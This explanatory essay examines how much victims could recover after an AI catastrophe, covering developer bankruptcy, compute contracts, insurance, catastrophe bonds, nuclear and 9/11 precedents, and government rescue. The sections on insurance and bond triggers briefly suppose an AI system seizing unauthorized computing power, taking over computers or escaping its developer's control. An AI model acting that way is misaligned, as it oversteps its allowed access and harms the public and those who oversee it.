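When the asbestos company Manville left bankruptcy in 1988, a trust for its victims received rights to as much as 80% of the company's stock, and later a share of its profits. Manville had healthy businesses in insulation and other building products, and its shares eventually brought the trust a lot of money. But far more people fell ill than the planners had expected. The trust was short of cash within two years. From 1995 it paid only 10% of the value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%.

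Manville could stop selling asbestos and still have products that people wanted. A developer that sells little besides access to its models has fewer other sources of revenue, which matters most if a government bans the model or no customer will trust it. Its most valuable property might be the weights of the model that caused the catastrophe, and a court could be reluctant to sell those to the highest bidder.

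Reorganization would help victims much more at a company with other sources of income. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If half of that continued after an AI catastrophe and went to victims, they would receive $66 billion a year, or $660 billion over ten years. That is five times the cash Alphabet had at the end of 2025, although money that arrives over a decade is worth less than the same sum today. The 50% share is only an illustration, and it becomes less plausible the more Google's search and advertising rely on the AI models involved in the catastrophe.

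### Other creditors

Victims would not be the only people with claims on a bankrupt developer. American bankruptcy law pays creditors roughly in this order:

1. Lenders with a claim on particular assets (secured creditors) collect from those assets.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself come next, including lawyers and suppliers who keep the business running, followed by certain taxes and a limited amount of unpaid wages.
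3. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. Accident victims normally belong here, along with most suppliers and the holders of unsecured bonds.
4. Shareholders receive anything left over.

Punitive damages rank below ordinary unsecured claims in a liquidation, so a large punitive award may be worth nothing once the company has failed. Shareholders who sue because the company misled them about its risks generally rank with other shareholders, behind the victims. Holders of convertible notes rank as creditors until they exchange the notes for shares, and as shareholders afterwards. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice, which would put the noteholders behind the victims too.

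Anthropic has little debt, but it has agreed to buy or lease an enormous amount of computing, so victims could face large competing claims in the third group. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of these obligations fall before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. OpenAI had commitments of about $665 billion at the end of 2025, running to 2030, and kept most of them off its balance sheet.

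These are mostly payments for services that suppliers have yet to provide, so they don't count as debt today. Bankruptcy could turn some of them into debt. A company in bankruptcy can keep a contract if it goes on paying in full. If it rejects the contract instead, it can stop paying, and the supplier has an unsecured claim for its losses. A developer that hoped to reorganize would have to keep enough contracts to run its models, so those suppliers would in effect get their money before the victims.

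Suppliers' claims would come to much less than $900 billion. When the contracts totaled $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of that was conditional (for instance, on a supplier raising money for a data center) or one side could still cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That leaves about $682 billion. Suppliers would also have to subtract what they could earn by renting the same computers to someone else. If they could recover 56% of the contract price, their claims would total about $300 billion. They might recover far less, and so claim more, after a catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI in general.

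The type of contract also affects how much a creditor can claim. American law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on an abandoned building, usually to between one and three years' rent. Anthropic has a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Kentucky, and the landlord might be unable to claim most of that rent. The limit does not apply to chip leases or cloud computing contracts. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large computing contracts and leases, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

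Suppose a failed developer has $250 billion left after paying secured and priority creditors. Victims have $1,000 billion in claims, and other unsecured creditors have $300 billion. Claims total $1,300 billion, so each creditor receives 250/1,300 of its claim, or about 19 cents on the dollar. Victims collect $192 billion and the other creditors $58 billion. With no other creditors, victims would collect the full $250 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar.

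| | Assets | Victims' claims | Other claims | Victims receive | Per dollar of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other unsecured creditors | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | none | $250 billion | 25 cents |
| Suppliers resell much of the capacity | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | $300 billion | $192 billion | 19 cents |
| Suppliers resell none of it | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | $682 billion | $149 billion | 15 cents |
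| Reorganized business is worth another $250 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | $300 billion | $385 billion | 38 cents |

The last row assumes that the business keeps a fifth of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued it, excluding its cash. On these figures, a developer in Anthropic's position could pay victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe roughly $150 billion to $400 billion, not counting insurance. The upper end would change substantially under other assumptions about the surviving business.

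In general, if A is the value left for unsecured creditors and C is the total of their other claims, victims with damages D collect

A × D / (D + C)

whenever the claims exceed the assets. The amount rises with D, because a bigger group of victims gets a bigger share of the same pot. If the damages in the second row were $10,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, victims would collect $243 billion instead of $192 billion. The additional $51 billion would come from the computing suppliers. The developer would lose $250 billion either way.

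Suppliers have some reason to care about a developer's safety, since they lose money if the developer fails. Several of Anthropic's biggest suppliers are also its rivals or shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's cloud commitments, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If Anthropic went bankrupt, these four companies would compete with the victims for its cash.

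### Parent companies and subsidiaries

PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporate entity, so creditors know where to look for its assets. But many AI teams belong to larger corporate groups, where the amount victims can collect depends on the group's legal structure.

Suppose a parent company worth $3 trillion has an AI team that causes $200 billion of harm. If the team is a division, it has no legal existence apart from the parent, so the parent must pay for all of the harm. If the same team, with the same engineers, computers and risks, is a separate subsidiary with $5 billion in assets, victims can collect only $5 billion. Because of limited liability, the parent loses only its investment in the subsidiary.

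Victims have two main ways around this. They can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, but courts seldom agree unless the parent abused the separation, for example by mixing the subsidiary's money with its own or using the subsidiary to commit fraud. Victims can also argue that the parent itself did something wrong. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for pollution at a subsidiary's chemical plant just because it owns and controls the subsidiary, but that it can be liable if it ran the plant itself. By analogy, victims of an AI system might sue a parent whose own staff trained the model or decided to release it.

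Alphabet's corporate structure probably gives it little protection. Its subsidiary Google sells the Gemini models and also owns most of the group's profitable business, so a claim against Google would reach the advertising revenue without a court having to pierce the corporate veil.

SpaceX is harder to judge from the outside. Ortutay refers to its "AI division", but a journalist's description doesn't establish whether the old xAI business is legally part of SpaceX or a subsidiary. Victims could claim against the rockets and satellites if it is part of SpaceX itself, but would start with whatever the subsidiary owns if it is a separate company.

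Microsoft would owe damages for harm caused by a model that it built and released itself. If OpenAI caused the harm, Microsoft could lose its stake as a shareholder, but victims could not collect from Microsoft's other assets unless they proved that it had also done something wrong, perhaps in how it built OpenAI's model into its own products. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has the same protection. Victims could collect little from it anyway, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

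A parent can also limit a subsidiary's assets by taking out the profits as dividends, or by owning the chips and patents itself and renting them to the subsidiary. Courts can reverse some payments made before a bankruptcy, generally within two to four years, if the subsidiary was already insolvent or received too little in return. They usually will not reverse dividends that a healthy company paid long before anything went wrong.

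Even a developer without a parent company can rely on assets that its creditors can't reach. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate financing company, with about $35 billion of debt, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Because Anthropic doesn't own the chips, its creditors could not sell them.

The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that financing company's debt, which gave the lenders some protection. A lender can refuse to lend until a richer company promises to pay if the borrower fails. Accident victims cannot bargain for such a guarantee, since most of them have no dealings with the developer until its system harms them. Unless the law makes shareholders or executives pay personally, victims can collect only from the liable company.

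## How much could insurers and investors in catastrophe risk add?

Insurance can let a company pay for far more harm than its own assets would cover. A trucking firm that owns two trucks and owes money on both may still carry $1 million of liability cover, and a person hit by one of them collects from the insurer. The largest AI developers, by contrast, have far more assets than insurance. Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash, but the largest reported AI policy for a developer covers at most $300 million.

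### What developers have now

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained $300 million of cover for "emerging AI risks" through the insurance broker Aon. According to Dey (2025), summarizing the report for Reuters, another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits it already faced. Victims might not receive all of it, because many professional and cyber policies deduct the insured company's legal costs from the amount available for claims.

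In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, its largest claim so far and five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It is unclear how much came from the company's own funds, according to EconoFact.

Both companies have explored using investors' money to settle future claims, and OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself. A captive adds little to W, because if OpenAI moved $5 billion into one, victims would be collecting money from the captive that they could otherwise have collected from OpenAI. The total would rise only if the captive bought further cover from outside insurers. A captive might still help victims in a bankruptcy,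 depending on how OpenAI set it up, since computing suppliers would find it harder to claim money already reserved for accident victims.

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also wrote that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

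Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about how much insurance is available, because people in the industry agree with it. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for model providers. Brokers usually earn more when clients buy more cover, so Aon has little reason to understate how much is available.

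Some of the shortfall may exist because developers choose not to buy more insurance. A company with $250 billion in cash can pay a $300 million claim itself, and premiums usually exceed the claims that insurers expect to pay. Current policies may therefore understate how much cover insurers would sell at a high enough price. But these policies are small compared with other cover available to large companies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) points out that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for familiar risks such as property damage.

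### Why insurers offer so little

Insurers depend on their customers' accidents happening at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It can expect 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 claims. The insurer therefore needs only about $30 million beyond the expected cost to pay every claim in nearly every year.

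Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that the only danger is a defect in it. The defect has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would cost every business $1 million. The expected annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

The insurer needs to have the $10 billion ready, and the investors who provide it want to be paid for the risk. If they want an extra 10% a year, the insurer could hold $9 billion of their capital and charge $1 billion in premiums, with $900 million to pay the investors and $100 million to cover the expected loss. The premiums supply the rest of the $10 billion. When the accidents were unrelated, premiums of about $103 million would have been enough. Cover for the shared defect therefore costs nearly ten times as much, even though the businesses face the same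 average loss in both cases.

Real AI use is between these extremes but quite concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. Ordinary software has already caused many failures at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

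The risk of insuring the developer itself is even harder to diversify. There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to spread the risk widely. A new method of getting past safeguards might also work on several companies' models. The same insurer may also cover hospitals, banks and retailers that use the model, in which case their claims would come at the same time as the developer's.

Insurers also have little idea what premium to charge. They have decades of records on hurricanes and car accidents, but AI claims are few and vary enormously in size. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago come from much weaker systems. Developers also restrict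 access to some of their most capable models, so insurers may be unable to test them.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three parts outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much less the insurer knows than its customer. But in a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, over 90% wanted cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

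Regulators limit how much of this demand an insurer can meet. European rules, for example, require it to have enough capital to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. Without such rules, an insurer could collect premiums on a trillion dollars of AI cover and go bankrupt if the catastrophe came. The insurer would then be as judgment-proof as the developer, and its policy would add much less to W than its stated limit.

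### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies used to make no mention of AI, so they might have covered harm it caused. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many are now trying to remove it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have since applied to use such exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants.

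Some AI exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. AIG, however, obtained approval to use an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they affect the developer's W only indirectly. Suppose a hospital's AI system injures patients, who sue both the hospital and the company that built the model. If the hospital's policy excludes AI, its insurer won't pay the patients, and the developer may have to pay more of the damages. A developer with enough money can do that, but if a catastrophe bankrupts the developer, the exclusion deprives the patients of one of their few other sources of compensation.

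Silent cover was never very dependable. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya malware attack, which the insurers argued was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack could face the same argument if a foreign government was behind the attack.

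A few specialist companies sell policies written for AI. According to Allen, these policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would cover losses from a faulty chatbot but very little of the damage from a $1 billion accident.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

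The comparison with cyber insurance supports Abraham and Sharkey on everyday AI failures, because insurers did learn to cover data breaches, though it took them about 20 years. It is less encouraging for catastrophes, because cyber insurers still have no good way to cover an attack that hits everyone at once. Trout and colleagues themselves expect the largest AI risks, such as engineered weapons and loss of control, to need other arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and government support.

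### The size of the insurance industry

Very large losses end up mostly with reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Aon estimated their capital at $735 billion in mid-2025. That is nearly three times Anthropic's cash and more than three times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Global reinsurance capital, mid-2025 | $735 billion |
| Insured catastrophe losses, 2024 | $140 billion |
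| Insured catastrophe losses, ten-year average | about $94 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding, end of 2025 | about $60 billion |
| Yearly cyber insurance premiums | over $14 billion |

The loss figures are from Monte Carlo Today (2025), a daily publication for the reinsurance industry's annual meeting, and the cyber figure is from FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026). Reinsurance capital already includes catastrophe bonds, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

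Almost none of the $735 billion is set aside for an AI catastrophe. It belongs to many separate companies, each of which owes money only on the policies it has signed, and all of them have already promised it to other people. A reinsurer might use the same $1 billion to support $1 billion of cover against Florida hurricanes and another $1 billion against Japanese earthquakes, because both are unlikely to happen in the same year. If an AI catastrophe used up that money, homeowners in both places would lose their protection. Regulators and credit rating agencies watch for this, and reinsurers limit how much they can lose in any single event.

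A severe AI catastrophe could also reduce the capital available to pay claims, because reinsurers keep much of their money in bonds and shares, which might fall in value just as claims arrived. An engineered pandemic would bring life insurance claims, and an attack on payment systems would bring claims from businesses with cyber cover. Annual premiums across the cyber insurance market are about 0.4% of the $3.5 trillion average loss that Lloyd's calculated for such an attack.

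Insurers sometimes absorb enormous losses they did not anticipate. The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused around $40 billion in insured losses, and insurers paid most of that because few policies excluded terrorism. Many then stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and disrupted aviation. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way.

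As an upper limit, suppose reinsurers were willing to lose 5% of their capital, or about $37 billion, on one AI event. That is close to what September 11 cost insurers. It would be an unusually large amount to risk on something they can't yet price, and some of it would go to claims against businesses using the model before the developer's own policy paid anything.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors such as pension funds and hedge funds have far more money than insurers, and some already take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. They would work as follows:

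1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the separate company puts their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays investors a regular fee, called a coupon, much as it would pay an insurance premium.
4. If a catastrophe meets the conditions written into the bond (the trigger), the separate company releases some or all of the collateral, and investors lose that money.
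5. If no such catastrophe happens before the bond expires, investors get their money back.

Because investors put up the collateral at the start, nobody has to worry that they will fail to pay. The collateral also makes the cover expensive, because each dollar of it can back only one promise, while a reinsurer can use the same dollar to back several.

A proposal in AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year. They would charge that 2%, plus four to six times that amount for taking a risk that nobody understands well, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal calls this a starting point and suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if investors came to trust it or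 regulators required developers to take part.

These amounts depend on how much developers want to spend. At the same prices, $50 billion of cover would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that, since it had revenue of $17.0 billion in a single quarter, but investors would have to put almost as much into AI bonds as they now have in all catastrophe bonds.

The harder problem is that a developer has little reason to buy so much cover, because without it, bankruptcy would leave the victims to bear those losses. The price weakens the incentive further, since each dollar of expected payout costs the developer $5 to $7. Mandatory insurance, one of the main proposals for reform, would remove the choice.

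Investors also have reason to be cautious, because an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares, and most large investors own plenty of those. Ordinary catastrophe bonds are a useful way to spread risk because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on share prices elsewhere. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this costs money, and they would presumably want a higher coupon to pay for it.

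### What should trigger a payment?

Payouts from hurricane bonds often depend on something easy to measure, such as wind speed or air pressure at a given place. AI catastrophes have no similar measurement, though AI Frontiers discusses several imperfect substitutes.

A bond could pay when a court orders the developer to compensate victims. The payment would then match the developer's liability, but the court might take years to decide, and the investors' money would be tied up until then. A bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a certain amount of computing power. That would be much faster, but the payment might not match the damage. An AI system might take over many computers and do little damage, or help someone make a pathogen without gaining unauthorized access to any.

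The bond could also pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a set amount, which avoids arguing about which developer was responsible. Somebody would still have to decide which losses were AI-related, and insurers already have trouble doing that with their own claims. An industry-wide trigger could also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because one company's accident would use up cover that the others had helped to pay for. To counter this, AI Frontiers proposes charging developers with worse safety ratings a higher coupon.

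The proposal's preferred compromise is to set the money aside as soon as a specified technical failure occurs and pay it out once a court confirms liability. Victims would still have to wait, but the money would be safe from the developer's other creditors in the meantime.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how the conditions on a payout can delay it. The bank sold them in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. To keep investors from paying for minor outbreaks, the terms allowed a payout only after an outbreak had killed a minimum number of people, spread to several countries and lasted 12 weeks. COVID-19 did not meet the conditions until spring 2020, when it had already reached most of the world. The scheme then paid about $196 million. A pandemic is also much easier to recognize than an AI catastrophe, because health authorities already count the deaths.

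### How much insurance adds to W

The table lists several estimates of what one developer could collect and compares them with Anthropic's $250 billion and with a $200 billion catastrophe, which would cost about as much as Katrina.

| Assumption | Added to W | Share of Anthropic's cash | Share of a $200 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover | up to $0.3 billion | 0.1% | 0.15% |
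| The same, plus $0.5 billion of catastrophe bonds | $0.8 billion | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| An optimistic view of 2030 | $10 billion | 4% | 5% |
| Reinsurers risk 5% of their capital | $37 billion | 15% | 18% |

The $10 billion consists of $5 billion from insurers and $5 billion from catastrophe bonds. Both figures are generous, and the second assumes that a single developer could use all of the bonds. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues' sketch of a system for AI catastrophes has less private cover, about $500 million, with an industry fund above it.

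Insurance is worth slightly more to victims than the same amount of cash held by the developer, because a liability insurer generally pays the victims rather than the developer's other creditors. In the earlier example of a bankrupt developer with $250 billion, $1,000 billion owed to victims and $300 billion owed to others, an extra $10 billion in cash would bring the victims $7.7 billion, while a $10 billion insurance policy would bring them about $9.5 billion.

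Smaller developers have more to gain. A $300 million policy would equal more than half of what Z.ai raised in its IPO, although the two together would not cover a $1 billion accident. The largest developers would gain little, even on optimistic assumptions. Alphabet's profit averaged $11 billion a month in 2025, more than the $10 billion that insurers and bond investors might provide by 2030.

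## Would governments cover the rest?

After a catastrophe, only a government could raise more money than the whole reinsurance industry holds. In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the US government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman expected the government to become "the insurer of last resort" because AI would matter so much to the economy, but he did not want it to write OpenAI's insurance policies (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler transcript, 2025).

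An insurer of last resort could pay the victims, rescue the company or limit what the company owes. Victims might do equally well under any of the three options, but the options affect a developer's incentives very differently.

### Paying victims, rescuing the developer and capping liability

Suppose a developer with $250 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. If the government let it go bankrupt and then paid victims the remaining $750 billion, the shareholders would still lose everything, so the government's payment would hardly change the incentive to take care. The main exception is a smaller accident, where public relief may cover losses that the developer could have paid for itself.

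The government could instead rescue the developer by paying the victims on its behalf or lending it money on easy terms. If the shareholders expected to keep their shares, they would have much less to fear from a catastrophe.

Congress could also cap liability before a catastrophe. A cap of $100 billion would save this developer $150 billion afterward, which would weaken its incentive to take care. The developer would run out of money before reaching a cap of $400 billion, so a cap that high would make no difference to it.

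| Government's response to $1 trillion of harm | Developer loses | Victims receive | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 billion | $250 billion | nothing |
| Pays victims after bankruptcy | $250 billion | $1,000 billion | $750 billion |
| Rescues the developer completely | nothing | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Caps liability at $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | nothing |
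| Caps liability at $400 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion | nothing |

The table leaves out insurance and the developer's other creditors. A government can also combine these measures, for example by capping liability and paying victims from a public fund.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

When Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear plants in the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor suppliers were widely thought to need a limit on their liability. Congress provided one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has since extended it to the end of 2065. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how it would pay for an accident at a large reactor:

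1. Private insurers pay the first $500 million. Every plant site must carry this much cover, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the cost above that, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total.
3. If that is not enough, a surcharge of up to 5% on the owners' payments brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
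4. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

No accident has yet cost more than the first layer could pay. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs.

Supporters value the scheme because victims can be sure of some money. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. But collecting the full second layer could take more than six years, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year.

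The cap also looks low compared with damages from the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that the cap for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion.

A company that owns one reactor and causes an accident there would pay at most $165.9 million toward the victims' claims, about 1% of the $16.3 billion. Its insurers and the owners of the other reactors would pay the rest. Many utilities could afford far more than that, so the scheme weakens the incentive to prevent accidents that liability gives them. They still have other reasons to prevent a meltdown, since it would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars.

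Under the original act, the government promised to pay damages above a plant's insurance, up to a limit. Congress phased this out for large reactors and made the industry share the cost instead. According to Trout, Congress worried that the government's promise would make owners less careful. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have the older arrangement. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays damages above that, up to a total of $560 million.

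Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar law for AI, with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap well above what developers could pay. Trout argued that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but doubted that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful. No AI startup had anything like $200 billion in 2024, so a cap at that level would have made no difference to Anthropic then. Anthropic now has about $250 billion in cash, so the same cap would reduce what it stands to lose.

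### The airlines after September 11

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a law that combined all three kinds of support. It gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had, about $1.5 billion for each hijacked plane. It created the victims' fund that Kenneth Feinberg ran.

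The fund paid about $7 billion to the families of the dead and to about 2,700 injured people, without requiring them to show that an airline had been careless. About 97% of eligible families joined. The others could still sue, but they had to share the airlines' insurance with the owners of destroyed buildings, who claimed billions of dollars.

The law could not have made the airlines less careful before the attacks, because nobody knew Congress would pass it. But other companies, including AI developers, now know how quickly Congress can protect an industry that the economy needs. The protection was still far from complete. Officials approved less than $2 billion of the $10 billion available in loan guarantees, and United Airlines filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, days after they rejected its application.

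Most people also saw the airlines partly as victims of the hijackers. An AI developer might get similar sympathy if terrorists stole its model and used it in an attack. It would probably get much less if it had lost control of its own system, or if its employees had warned that the safeguards were weak.

### Terrorism reinsurance

The same attacks led many insurers to stop covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses so that they will keep offering cover. The Treasury must first certify that an event was an act of terrorism, and total insured losses must exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that.

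Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums and has $2.2 billion in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $600 million, and the government pays the other $1.6 billion. Insurers and the government together owe no more than $100 billion for a year's attacks. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the Treasury can later recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on business insurance.

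Trout reports evidence that the program has made insurers less careful about terrorism risk than similar programs in other rich countries have. But Trout counts it as a success in one respect, because the government's predictable promise persuaded private insurers to take on more of the risk. The program made no payments in its first two decades because the Treasury never certified an attack.

The terrorism insurance program would add little to an AI developer's ability to pay. A disaster that an AI system caused by itself would not count as terrorism, and the program doesn't cover professional liability insurance, which is probably how insurers would classify much of a developer's cover. The program could help businesses with damaged property if terrorists used AI to attack them, but its $100 billion limit is about half the cost of Hurricane Katrina and 3% of the average loss in the Lloyd's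 payment-system scenario.

### How the chance of a rescue affects incentives

Economists use the term "charity hazard" for the tendency to take less care when expecting a government rescue. Trout points out that a government cannot credibly promise never to rescue a vital industry. After a disaster, a rescue may be the cheaper choice, and the companies know this in advance.

Let b stand for the probability that the government rescues the developer completely after a catastrophe. If the developer would otherwise lose min(D, W), its expected loss from the catastrophe falls to

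(1 − b) × min(D, W).

With W at $250 billion and b at 50%, a developer that causes $1 trillion of harm expects to lose $125 billion. It has the same incentive to avoid that catastrophe as a developer with half as much money and no chance of rescue.

| Harm | Expected loss if b = 0 | If b = 10% | If b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $180 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $225 billion | $125 billion |
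| $3.5 trillion | $250 billion | $225 billion | $125 billion |

Charity hazard matters most for harms that the developer could otherwise pay for. With no prospect of rescue, the developer would bear the full cost of $200 billion of harm, and a 50% chance of rescue halves the cost it expects to bear. For $3.5 trillion of harm, it would bear only 7 cents on the dollar even without a rescue, and the same chance of rescue lowers this to less than 4 cents. The probability of rescue would vary with the size of the harm, because a government has less reason to rescue a company that can pay its own bills.

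Rescues are also rarely complete. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80% in return. After Fukushima, the Japanese government gave the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, money to compensate victims and took a majority of the votes in the company. The company survived, but its shares had already lost about 90% of their value.

If a rescue spares shareholders only a fraction s of their loss, the expected loss is (1 − b × s) × min(D, W). If b is 50% and s is 20%, the $250 billion loss falls to $225 billion instead of $125 billion. A government that expects to rescue a developer can therefore preserve most of the incentive by making sure shareholders lose most of their money. It could also charge developers in advance for its guarantee, as one reform proposal suggests.

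A rescue can also protect the companies that do business with the developer. When the US government rescued AIG in 2008, AIG's trading partners received full payment, even though its shareholders lost heavily. If a developer's computing suppliers expected the same treatment, they would have less reason to care whether the developer was safe.

### Is frontier AI too big to fail?

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would harm others so much that the government feels forced to save it. Trout argues that charity hazard arises in frontier AI under two conditions: a catastrophe must be large enough to provoke an emergency response, and the government must regard the industry as critical to the economy or national security. Trout considers the first condition met, given the risks experts describe, and thinks the second is becoming more likely to be met under presidents of both parties.

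The best-known dispute about a rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" or guarantee could help finance data centers. A guarantee would lower the cost of OpenAI's loans and let it borrow more. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would replace it. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reports that Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials also said the administration had no plans to consider one.

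These statements are weak evidence about what would happen after a catastrophe, because Friar was talking about loans. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide*, Altman wrote that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, but he accepted that the state had a role as insurer of last resort in a catastrophe such as a nationwide AI cyberattack. Even in that role, a government could compensate the victims and still let the developer go bankrupt.

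Sacks's argument works well for a single company that runs out of money. Albergotti (2025) makes a similar argument in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, writing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley, so technology companies are not comparable to the banks that governments rescued. Both arguments are weaker for a catastrophe that drives customers and investors away from every frontier developer at once, because other companies could then struggle to take over the failed developer's work.

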